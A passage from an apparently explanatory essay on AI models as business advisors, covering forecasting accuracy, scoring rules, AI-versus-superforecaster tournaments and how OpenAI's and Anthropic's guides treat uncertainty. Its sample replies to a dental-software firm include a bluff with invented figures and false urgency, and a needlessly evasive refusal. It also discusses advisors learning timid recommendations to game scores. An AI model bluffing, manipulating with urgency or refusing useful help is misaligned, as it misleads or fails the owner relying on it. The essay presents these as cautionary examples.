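The trendslop researchers also recommend asking the model for real companies that succeeded or failed with each option before asking it for advice. Starting with the failures makes sense, since people write more about companies that succeeded. Nobody has tested whether this improves the advice. The model may also misremember a case or make one up, so the owner should look up any example that matters to the decision.

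They also suggest having models widen the range of options and leaving the choice to people. In a randomised trial with 305 MBA students, *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* found that those who had help from a language model came up with more alternatives. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* likewise found that prompting reliably makes a model's answers more varied. But the Kenyan business owners already had more than twenty suggestions each, and the weaker owners seemed to lack a way to choose among them.

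An AI advisor can name the conditions under which each option would be the best choice. Romasanta and colleagues found that asking for pros and cons didn't shift GPT-5's strongest preferences, and asking for conditions might not either. But the conditions are useful even if the model still favours the same option, because the owner can check whether they hold.

### Cheap or expensive for the dental firm

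Suppose the owner asks whether to become the cheapest supplier or charge more for better service. A model with the usual preference would recommend better service. With conditions attached, the reply could look like this:

> I lean towards charging more for better service, but I'd tell most small firms that, so it's worth checking against your own numbers. Charging more pays if at least 480 of your 600 customers would stay at $2,400 a year and you can provide the extra help for about $200 a practice. Being cheap pays if you can cut the cost of serving a practice from $1,200 to about $700 and price is the main reason practices turn you down. I'd start with your support records. The cheap version may be realistic if most of your costs come from phone calls that a better guide would prevent, but not if they come from problems that need a person. Then I'd offer the $2,400 service to 30 customers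 and see whether at least 24 take it. I wouldn't offer the extra help at a lower price than you charge now, because you'd need thousands more customers to make up for it.

Twenty-four is 80% of 30, the same share as 480 of 600. A result close to 24 is weak evidence either way, because with only 30 customers, chance could easily move the count up or down by two or three. If only ten accept, the owner can drop the idea, even if many articles recommend it.

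## Putting probabilities on a plan

The advice to charge more for better service depends on conditions that may not hold, such as 480 of the dental firm's 600 customers staying at the higher price. An advisor can estimate how likely each condition is and how likely the whole plan is to work. Psychologists have studied for decades how well people make such estimates, and forecasting tournaments now show how AI compares.

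### What makes people good forecasters

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going (Harford, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, 2026). He then collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts typically gave probabilities to three outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same. On average, they did about as well as someone who gave all three outcomes the same probability, and worse than simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue. Outcomes they called impossible happened about 15% of the time.

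Other people were much better at this. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions about world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. According to *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, the project's combined forecasts beat those of an official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. The project called its top 2% of volunteers superforecasters. About 70% of them stayed in the top group the following year, so they weren't just lucky. Superforecasters also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other volunteers predicted events 100 days away.

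Superforecasters usually started from a base rate and only then considered what was special about the case. They also changed their forecasts often, by small amounts, as news came in. These habits can partly be taught, since about an hour of training improved volunteers' accuracy by roughly 10%.

The project also gained a lot from averaging forecasts, which the Brier score helps explain. Suppose one forecaster gives an event 60%, another gives it 80%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, but their average forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The score of an average forecast is never worse than the forecasters' average score, and it is better whenever they disagree. It can still be worse than the best forecaster's score. Similarly, in the crowdfunding tournament, averaging the best model's ranking with the best investor's produced a worse ranking than the model's alone.

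Averaging works best among forecasters of similar skill. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes a 2024 study in which Tetlock and others averaged the forecasts of several AI models. The average was about as accurate as a crowd of educated people who were not elite forecasters. Showing the models the crowd's forecasts improved their accuracy by 17% to 28%, but averaging the human and AI forecasts improved it more.

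Subject expertise seems to improve forecasts less than one might expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate on 38 questions about risks such as AI, climate change and nuclear war.

### Why honest probabilities get the best score

An advisor might try to improve its score by exaggerating or hedging. The Brier score makes this pointless. Suppose the advisor believes that an event has probability *p* but states *q*. With probability *p* the event happens and the score is (1 − *q*)², and otherwise the score is *q*². The expected score is

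*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first term on the right depends on what the advisor states. It is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, so the advisor gets the lowest (best) expected score by stating exactly what it believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *strictly proper*.

Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the score were the gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring. An advisor who believes an event is 70% likely and says so would have an average gap of 0.42 (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). Saying 100% would cut it to 0.30, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

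The second term, *p*(1 − *p*), remains however good the advisor is. Someone who knew that an event had exactly a 50% chance would still score 0.25 on it. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) points out that forecasting differs in this way from tests such as mathematics, where a perfect model would always be certain and right.

The same algebra separates calibration from the ability to tell cases apart. If the advisor gives *q* to a group of claims and a fraction *f* of them come true, the group's average score is (*q* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*). Let *b* be the fraction of all claims that come true. Averaging over the groups gives a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

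Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average of (*q* − *f*)², resolution is the average of (*f* − *b*)², and uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*). Here are the advisors from the earlier example, each of whom made ten claims about the dental firm, five of which came true:

| What the advisor stated | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
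|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every claim | 0.09 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 50% for every claim | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% for five claims (four true), 20% for five (one true) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Resolution is close to ranking ability, but it ignores whether the higher probabilities go to the more likely outcomes. If the last advisor swapped the two probabilities, its resolution would stay at 0.09, but its calibration error would rise to 0.36.

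*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) applied this formula to questions from Polymarket, a betting site, giving the models only the text of each question. For Claude Opus on recent questions, the calibration error was 0.012, the resolution 0.034 and the uncertainty 0.215, for a Brier score of 0.193. Perfect calibration would have improved the score only to 0.181, because the model mainly struggled to tell which events would happen. Calibration was the main problem with the mathematical conjectures, where Khaitan and colleagues found an average stated probability of 62% and a success rate of 10%.

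### AI against the best human forecasters

AI models with good research tools have improved very quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that models would catch up in late 2026.

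In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It ranked slightly above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events.

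The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, and the institute relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. In spring 2026, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, by Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, pointed out that superforecasters still led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on the platform questions. Always answering 50% scores 50 on this scale. By August, Cassi led by 76.6 to 75.6.

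For the dental firm, the bigger problem is that ForecastBench gives its forecasters a recent market price for each of these questions, from ten days before the forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, calculated in *The Copier Line* that copying that price would score about 70.9. The institute's own simple baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always saying 50%. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. No betting market covers how many dentists will sign up with one software supplier, so the owner's advisor will have no price to start from.

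Tournaments run by the forecasting website Metaculus are a better guide because the AI systems can't see the human experts' forecasts. In the spring 2026 tournament, a team of ten experienced human forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answered the same 99 questions. The people had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the AI systems had an hour and a half.

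Metaculus compares two teams by dividing the probability one team gave to the actual outcome by the probability the other gave, then multiplying the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A score of −20 means the AI team typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the human team did.

| Tournament | AI team's score against the human team |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
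| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is practically zero, and Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that it could easily be due to chance. But the four best individual forecasters were all people. Again, averaging helped only up to a point, since a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition in August, outside these team contests. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company but had argued a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

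Most of the top systems are specialised forecasting programs, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind them. The larger difference is in the questions. Metaculus's spring questions were precisely worded and mostly settled within a few months, whereas the dental firm's plan takes three years and its owner first has to decide what counts as success.

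### Stock returns and scientific advances

A model that does well in forecasting tournaments may still give wrong probabilities on other subjects. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) took 500 randomly chosen cases, gave GPT-4o ten years of a stock's monthly returns in each, and asked what the stock would return next. GPT-4o's forecasts averaged 2.0% a month, compared with 1.38% in the data it saw and 1.12% in the returns that followed.

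GPT-4o also gave ranges that were supposed to contain the result 80% of the time, but they did so only about 69% of the time. Most of the misses were returns above the range, so the model underestimated how often large gains happen, even though it was too optimistic about the typical month. The range of the stock's past returns, with the top and bottom tenths cut off, would have contained the result 78% of the time, so the base rate alone was better calibrated than the model in this test.

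GPT-4o also gave too much weight to recent returns when it ranked stocks. The best of several improved prompts reduced this tendency by only about 30%. GPT-4o is old and the newest models may do better, but an owner whose sales have just had two good quarters should check how much the advisor's forecast depends on those quarters.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) found a different weakness. Its test, CUSP, asked six models questions based on 4,760 scientific advances. GPT-5.4 chose the approach behind an advance correctly from four options 79% of the time. But when asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, no model was right more than 53% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. The models' confidence on these date questions was also off by 16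 to 31 percentage points on average.

This pattern is worrying for strategy, because an advisor could explain very well how a plan might work and have no idea whether it will. The yes-or-no questions were unusually hard, though. Many of the false ones were altered versions of real findings, so the models had to notice a subtle change as well as forecast. On a sample of AI advances, people got 73% right and GPT-4o got 52.5%, but the people answered after the events and may have remembered some of them.

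All six models also predicted that advances would come later than they did. Some of this error comes from the choice of events, which included only advances that had already happened by March 2026. That leaves out everything that took longer than expected, so even a sensible forecaster would look too slow. But the choice of events can't explain all of the error. Alexander notes that this summer, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics this year, one of a long run of forecasts that underestimated AI.

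GPT-4o's stock forecasts were too optimistic and these science forecasts were too cautious about timing, so an owner can't correct both by making every forecast slightly more pessimistic.

### Four conditions at 75% each

Earlier, the advisor worked out that focusing on practices with new owners could bring the dental firm from 600 customers to about 1,100 in three years. Suppose the plan needs four things to be true:

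- About a third of changes of supplier follow the sale of a practice.
- New owners choose the software themselves.
- Brokers introduce the firm to new owners before its rivals reach them.
- Half of those new owners choose the firm.

The advisor gives each of the four conditions a 75% chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.75⁴, or 32%. Without that calculation, a reader could easily think the plan is likely to succeed because each condition sounds likely.

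The four conditions probably aren't independent. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and each condition fails in 25 of them. If all four fail in the same 25, the plan works in the other 75. But the plan never works if each condition fails in a different 25, because every future then has one failure. So when each condition has a 75% chance of holding, the plan's overall chance could be anywhere from 0% to 75%.

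Some links help the plan. A strong economy might lead to more sales of practices and make new owners more willing to spend money on software. Other links hurt it. If large dental chains are buying most of the practices, many practices will be sold, but the chains' head offices will choose the software.

The advisor can deal with this by estimating each condition on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. It might give 75% for the first condition, 80% for the second if the first holds, and then 85% and 90% for the third and fourth. Multiplying probabilities estimated this way is always correct, and here it gives a 46% chance that all four conditions hold.

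Small errors still compound quickly. If an advisor gives each of a plan's four independent steps a 75% chance of success when it should be 65%, the plan's chance of success is 18% rather than 32%.

### Adjusting towards similar firms

A superforecaster would instead have started by asking how often similar firms grow this much. Suppose 15 of 100 small software companies grew their customer numbers by at least 80% over three years. This base rate includes firms that grew this much by luck or by a route nobody had planned, which the four conditions leave out.

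The advisor can combine the two figures with a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

adjusted estimate = base rate + *w* × (detailed estimate − base rate).

| Weight on the detailed estimate | Adjusted chance of reaching 1,100 customers |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 0.75 | 28% |

The weight should depend on how well such detailed estimates have predicted results in the past. Hardly any advisor has that record for business plans, so the advisor should state the weight it chose and show how other weights would change the result. Suppose the plan would earn the firm $600,000 if it worked and lose $150,000 if it didn't. It then breaks even at a 20% chance of success (150 ÷ 750), which is inside the range in the table. The detailed estimate of 32% made the plan look clearly worthwhile, but after the adjustment the decision is close, so the owner should try the plan on a small scale first.

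Choosing the comparison group takes judgement too. The 100 companies might include only firms that still exist. If another 25 were operating at the start of the period but later closed, the rate is 15 out of 125, or 12%. Young firms also tend to grow faster than established ones, so the owner should ask which firms the figure covers and where it came from.

### Only the chosen option gets a score

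These methods work for weather because it rains or stays dry whatever the forecaster says. Strategic forecasts are usually of the form "if we do X, Y will follow", and the owner sees the result only of the option the firm takes.

Suppose the advisor says that focusing on new owners has a 24% chance of reaching 1,100 customers and general advertising has a 10% chance. The owner chooses the first plan. In three years, it will be clear whether that plan reached 1,100 customers, but nobody can score the forecast for advertising because it wasn't tried. An advisor that favoured the first plan could have given advertising a 2% chance without affecting its score.

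Scoring only the recommended plan could also make the advisor timid. By the derivation above, even an honest advisor has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.18 for the new-owner plan but 0.05 for a plan that is 95% certain to add ten customers. An advisor trained to get a low score on its own recommendations would learn to recommend the second plan, however much the first might be worth.

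The advice can also change the outcome. Suppose the advisor warns of a 70% chance that at least 150 customers will leave this year. The owner phones all of them, fixes their complaints, and loses only 80. The advisor scores 0.49, worse than a forecast of 50% would have scored, even though the warning may have been very useful. A forecast can also help make itself true, if a low probability of success persuades the salespeople not to try.

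Even a perfect "if" forecast may not answer the owner's question. Alexander's example is a forecast of the economy if the Democrats win an election. A bad economy might be the reason they win, so a forecast of a bad economy could be correct even if their policies do no harm. Similarly, the dental firm is more likely to cut its prices when customers are already leaving. "If the firm cuts its prices, it will probably have fewer customers next year" could then be true even if price cuts attract customers.

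Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on such conditional questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Its researchers think models have improved since then but still do worse than the best people. To measure this properly, they are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can do what a firm can't: return to an earlier point, change one decision and see what happens.

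### Checks that need no outcome

Consistency checks like those described earlier can expose bad forecasts before any results are in. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) looked for a *Dutch book*, a set of bets against a forecaster that makes money whatever happens. Suppose the advisor gives the dental firm a 40% chance of ending up with fewer than 700 customers, 45% for 700 to 1,099, and 30% for 1,100 or more. If someone sold the advisor a ticket on each outcome for 40, 45 and 30 cents, with the winning ticket paying $1, they would collect $1.15 and pay out only $1.

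Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about future stock returns, putting each question in a separate session. On average, they could build a Dutch book against every model, with a guaranteed profit ranging from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). Better models may simply do better at both, but the owner could still use this check to choose between two advisors.

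GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, became less consistent when questions linked two stocks or several days, and when the prompt named the company or added a news headline. A business plan has many linked parts and a lot of background, so the advisor should expect its probabilities to be less consistent there too.

A user can check an advisor's conditional forecasts for a plan against its overall forecast. Suppose the advisor gives a 40% chance that the main rival cuts its prices. It gives the plan a 10% chance of working if that happens and 40% if it doesn't. The plan's overall chance of working must then be 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 40% = 28%. If the advisor says 45% in a separate chat, at least one of the four numbers is wrong.

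### Early indicators with dates

A three-year forecast can be scored only once, after three years. The advisor can get useful feedback much sooner by also predicting what the firm should see along the way, and by when.

Take the condition that half of new owners choose the firm. Suppose that if this is false, the real share is a quarter. The advisor writes down that at least 8 of the first 20 new owners should sign up by 30 June. If the condition is true, this will happen about 87% of the time, and if it is false, about 10% of the time. The advisor can work out in advance how much the result should change its mind:

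| Result by 30 June | Chance that half of new owners choose the firm | Chance that all four conditions hold |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 75% | 32% |
| At least 8 sign up | 96% | 41% |
| Fewer than 8 sign up | 31% | 13% |

Good news raises the chance of success only moderately, because the other three conditions are still uncertain. Bad news should probably stop the plan.

Forecasting early indicators also gives the advisor a record the owner can check. The advisor might make a dozen such forecasts in the first year, about brokers' introductions, customers leaving and sign-ups, and the owner can compute their Brier score. Twelve forecasts are too few to measure calibration well, but enough to expose an advisor that is repeatedly wrong when it says 90%.

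An indicator becomes useless if the firm pursues it for its own sake. Salespeople who know the target is 8 could reach it by offering new owners a large discount, so the forecast should specify the normal price.

### Forecasting both sides of a trial

When a firm picks one option, only the forecast for that option can be scored. A small trial removes much of this problem because the firm tries both options at once. In the trial proposed earlier, the dental firm writes to 600 practices and offers 20% off to half of them, chosen at random. Before the letters go out, the advisor can forecast both groups' results, for example a 50% chance that at least 15 practices sign up at the normal price and a 20% chance that at least 30 sign up at the discount. The owner can then score both forecasts. The random choice also keeps the firm's reasons for considering a price cut from distorting the comparison.

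The advisor should make these forecasts even when the trial will settle the question. If the advisor gives the discount a 90% chance of attracting 30 practices and only 18 sign up, the owner learns something about how reliable the advisor's forecasts are, as well as how well the discount works.

Trials can't help with every decision. The firm can't test an acquisition by buying half its rival, and a discount for 300 practices won't provoke the price war that a nationwide discount might. For those choices, the advisor has to rely on how similar firms have fared, and its probabilities deserve much less trust than those it has tested on letters.

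## Admitting limits without refusing

When a trial can't settle a decision, the dental firm's owner has to rely on advice that nobody can test beforehand. The advisor has to say so and still give useful advice. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published guides to how they want their models to do this.

### What the two guides ask for

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks five kinds of answer from best to worst:

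1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

According to the Spec, this ranking does not justify hiding doubt. The model should use its reasoning and tools to reduce its doubt, then mention any that remains if it would or should affect what the user does. Mentioning doubt matters more when the doubt is large or a mistake would have serious consequences, so answers to strategic questions should nearly always include some. By default, the model should express doubt in everyday language such as "I think" or "it might be", without percentages.

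In one of the Spec's examples, which is close to business advice, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. A good reply gives the reasons that reports suggest, adds one that might apply, and mentions that neither company has confirmed anything. Stating one reason as fact breaks the guideline, and so does answering only that it's hard to say and all speculation.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec. It added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August (*Model Release Notes*, 2026) and rewrote the document in October, so the ranking and the advice on percentages may have changed.

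In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith describe how the company wants its models to behave. The document warns that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and lists faults that would make a model less useful, including wishy-washy replies, needless caveats, and poor answers to financial questions out of excessive caution. It does not rank answers. If the model helps with only part of a task, it should make clear which part it has left out.

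The constitution is just as firm about honesty. It asks for calibrated uncertainty, so the model should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also treats as dishonest what it calls "epistemic cowardice", which is giving a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy or placate someone. An advisor would be doing this if it thought the dental firm's target was hopeless but called it "ambitious".

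OpenAI's ranking is easier to apply than Anthropic's approach, which relies more on the model's judgement. Askell and Carlsmith worry that a model trained on a narrow rule, such as always recommending professional help, might conclude that protecting itself matters more than the person asking. This could plausibly explain useless refusals, though they present it as a risk, not a finding.

Both companies also have a commercial reason to discourage refusals, since they sell the models.

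### Applying the ranking to each part

A strategic answer contains many claims, and some are much more likely to be right than others, so the ranking gives poor results if the advisor applies it to the whole answer.

OpenAI gives only an order, so suppose a confident right answer earns 5 points, a hedged right answer 4, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −6. If a claim has probability *p* of being right, the expected scores are:

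- with a hedge, 4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1
- without one, 5*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 6

Hedging beats silence when *p* is above 20%, and stating the claim plainly beats hedging when *p* is above 83%. Here are four claims the advisor might make to the dental firm, with made-up probabilities:

| Claim | Chance it is right | Best treatment | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching 2,000 practices means winning more than half of those that leave rivals | 95% | State it plainly | 4.45 |
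| Practices turn the software down mainly because moving records is a nuisance | 60% | Hedge | 2.00 |
| Moving their records for free would double sign-ups | 25% | Hedge | 0.25 |
| The main rival will cut its price by exactly 10% next year | 5% | Don't predict it | 0 |

Treating each claim separately earns 6.70 points on average, compared with 5.25 for hedging all four and −3.65 for stating all four confidently. The chance that all four claims are true is under 1%, assuming they are independent, so an advisor that judges the answer only as a whole says nothing. It earns 0, and the owner doesn't hear even the first claim, which was nearly certain.

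The third claim can be worth including even though it is probably wrong and OpenAI ranks a hedged wrong answer below no answer, because the advisor has to choose what to say before it is clear which claims are wrong. A one-in-four chance of doubling sign-ups is worth mentioning if the firm can test the idea cheaply. The same odds would not be enough for an acquisition, where the loss from a wrong guess is far greater than one point, so the threshold for speaking up should depend on what the owner might do with the claim.

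If that threshold is too high, the advisor withholds many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut the error rate to 5% by declining whenever it is unsure, the model must discard more than half of its correct answers, and would answer fewer than 40 out of 100 questions. Good calibration doesn't prevent this, because the model's confidence scores don't reliably rank correct answers above wrong ones. Hedging keeps the correct answers available, as long as the owner notices the hedge.

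### What OpenAI's compliance tests measure

OpenAI has tested how well its models follow the Spec, using 596 short conversations that cover 225 of the Spec's requirements (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Each conversation comes with a note on what would count as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking grades the tested model's reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7.

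| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models clearly do better than GPT-4o, though part of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules that OpenAI wrote after training them. The differences among the newest models mean much less. Two percentage points is about 12 conversations, which could easily be chance, and the model with the highest score is also the grader. People checked the prompts and grading notes, but a model may still give higher scores to replies that resemble its own.

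The tests are too broad and too easy for the dental firm's purposes. They average fewer than three conversations per requirement, so they can't show much about how well a model expresses doubt. Guo and Wolfe warn that the prompts are simple and everyday, and that the scores aren't weighted by importance. Longer conversations are planned, but the tests don't yet cover an owner who keeps pressing for a better answer.

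The tests also measure whether a reply follows the rules, but a plan can state its assumptions, hedge in the right places and still lose the firm money. To find out whether a model's "I think" deserves any trust, someone would have to collect many claims it made with those words and count how many came true.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target, usually zero to three months ahead of the models' actual behavior. The company tests truthfulness and sycophancy separately.

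### Three replies to the dental firm

Suppose the owner has asked how to win the market, set a target of 2,000 practices in three years, and supplied the figures used earlier. The first reply is a bluff:

> To win the market, cut your price by 15%, hire six salespeople and launch a referral scheme. Firms like yours that do this typically triple their customers within three years, so you should reach about 2,000 practices. Your main rival won't be able to match your service. Start with the price cut this month, because the opportunity won't last.

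People like replies of this kind because they are clear and can be acted on today. But the advisor invented the figures in the plan, and it used the word "typically" when nobody has counted firms like this one. The claim about the rival is also a guess, and the advisor mentioned a closing window only to hurry the owner. Anthropic's constitution lists false urgency among the forms of manipulation that a model should never use against a user's interests.

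The second reply is a useless refusal:

> Winning a market depends on your product, prices, competitors and the wider economy, among other things. As an AI, I can't predict how your business will perform, and this isn't financial advice. I suggest doing thorough market research and consulting a qualified professional before making any decisions.

Everything in this reply is true, which makes it tempting for an advisor that wants to avoid mistakes, but the owner already knew all of it. The reply doesn't suggest what to research or which kind of professional to consult, and it makes no use of figures that were enough to show the target was unrealistic. OpenAI's ranking still rightly places this reply above the bluff, because it won't persuade anyone to hire six salespeople.

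The third reply is better:

> I don't think you can reach 2,000 practices in three years just by selling better. You now win about 10% of the practices that leave your rivals, and if your figures are right, you'd need about 60%. My best guess is that you should concentrate on practices that have just been sold, because the new owners are changing things anyway. That could take you to about 1,100 customers, though I'd put the chance at roughly one in four, partly because few small software firms grow that fast. Nobody can tell you whether a large software company will buy your main rival, so I'd avoid commitments that only pay off if it doesn't. Before you hire anyone, I'd offer your software at the normal price, with free transfer of records, to the next 20 new owners you can reach. If fewer than 8 have signed up by 30 June, I'd drop the plan. I'd also ask two practice brokers who chooses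 the software after a sale, and ask your accountant how much you could afford to lose on this.

The answer puts the bad news in the first two sentences in case the owner reads no further. The advisor states the arithmetic without a hedge and says what it depends on. If the 10% figure is wrong, the owner can correct it, and the conclusion will change. "I could be mistaken about this" would also be true, but it wouldn't tell the owner what to check.

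The reply includes a reason for the guess, so an owner who knows that new owners never change anything in their first year can reject the guess. The reply also includes a number there, contrary to OpenAI's default, because the decision depends on that number.

Nobody can know whether a business owner's rival will be taken over, so the advisor gives the owner a rule for making commitments without knowing. If the advisor said only "nobody can tell you," the owner would just have something else to worry about.

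The test has a date and a pass mark. If the guess is wrong, the firm has wasted some effort on 20 practices, whereas the bluff would have cost it six salaries before anyone noticed the mistake.

Like the refusal, the last paragraph refers the owner to other people, but it specifies who they are and what to ask each one. A broker sees many practices change hands and can answer in a minute a question that neither the owner nor the model can answer.

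The reply leaves out a disclaimer about being an AI, a list of other ideas, and praise for the owner's ambition, because none of these would help the owner decide.

### People accept uncertain advice

Research by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons suggests that whether clients ignore an advisor who admits doubt depends on what the doubt is about.

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 people made forecasts after receiving advice. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives the wordings used for baseball games. Some advisors said flatly that the Chicago Cubs would win. Others began with "I am not sure, but I think", and people thought less of them. But people did not think less of advisors who said that the Cubs had a 57% chance of winning, or that they were more likely to win. When people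 had to choose between two advisors, most preferred the one who gave uncertain advice. The one exception was that people disliked a confident advisor who added "probably".

The second set of studies measured whether people followed the advice. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 studies, ten of them about American sports, with 17,615 participants in total. In a typical study, each person predicted the total points in a football game and then saw an advisor's forecast. Half saw only a best guess, such as 45 points. The other half also saw a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. People then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the advisor's for a cash bonus.

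In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more often when it came with a range, although some of those differences could have been due to chance. In 10 of the studies, the advice came from a statistical model, so the results may well apply to AI.

One reason could be that a range lets people check their own guess. Someone who predicted 70 points and then sees a range of 30 to 60 has good cause to reconsider. The dental firm's owner might also reconsider the figure of 2,000 customers in three years if the advisor gave a range of 650 to 1,100.

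But in one study that varied the quality of the advice, adding a range made bad advice more persuasive by about as much as it did good advice. A bluffing advisor could therefore add "75% likely to be between 1,800 and 2,200 practices" and seem more trustworthy. The ranges in the studies came from past data or well-tested forecasts, whereas a model can make one up. Sports fans playing for a few dollars may also react differently from an owner with a business at stake.

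These studies suggest that advisors should express doubt as part of the claim itself. "This has about a one-in-four chance" is likely to be better received than "I'm not sure, but this might work". The paper *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”* suggests that the same applies to certainty.

An honest advisor should tell the owner when the doubt comes from its own ignorance, since somebody else may have the answer. "Nobody knows how many practices change hands each year" sounds better than "I don't know", but it would be false, because brokers do know.

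### Doubt doesn't always help people judge

An owner might accept a hedged answer and still trust it too much or too little. Mark Steyvers and colleagues measured this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They showed people three models' answers to factual questions, along with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal confidence matched their accuracy more closely than people's confidence did, and it was a better guide to which answers were right. With ordinary explanations, people usually trusted the models too much. Longer explanations increased people's confidence further, but the answers were no more accurate.

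In a second experiment, the explanations expressed different degrees of confidence. When the researchers chose the explanation that matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps became much smaller. So people respond to doubt in the wording, and it helps them when that doubt reflects how likely the answer is to be wrong. A developer can check whether it does on questions with known answers. Nobody has checked this for strategic questions, and an advisor that wrote "I think" at random wouldn't help readers judge which claims to trust.

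That may be why other experiments have found no benefit. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier work in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong, but no more accurate. It also cites a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated confidence affected what people believed about its answers, but its observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them. An owner who has watched the advisor's short-term forecasts succeed or fail for six months can judge its reliability better from that record than from how it words its answers.

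An AI's doubt can also have quite a small effect on people's confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which about 200 people rated their confidence in their own decisions on a seven-point scale. They averaged about 5.9 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it wasn't. The type of explanation made no difference to their confidence. When an owner badly needs to slow down, a single "I'm less certain here" from an AI advisor is unlikely to be enough.

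Marking doubt separately for each part of an answer, as the good reply does, may have a drawback. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing people how unsure a model was. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more. Marking it for the relations stated in the answer led people to click fewer links, search the web less, and report relying more on the AI. Marking the relations also lowered people's confidence in their own conclusions, as did a single mark for the whole answer.

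People may have treated the confidence labels as a substitute for checking. If the advisor labels one claim "solid" and another "a guess", the owner may feel the checking is done. So the good reply gives the owner something to check outside the conversation, such as the sales records, the brokers or the next 20 new owners. No experiment described here tested whether this works, but it at least doesn't leave the checking to the model that made the claims.

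### Words or percentages

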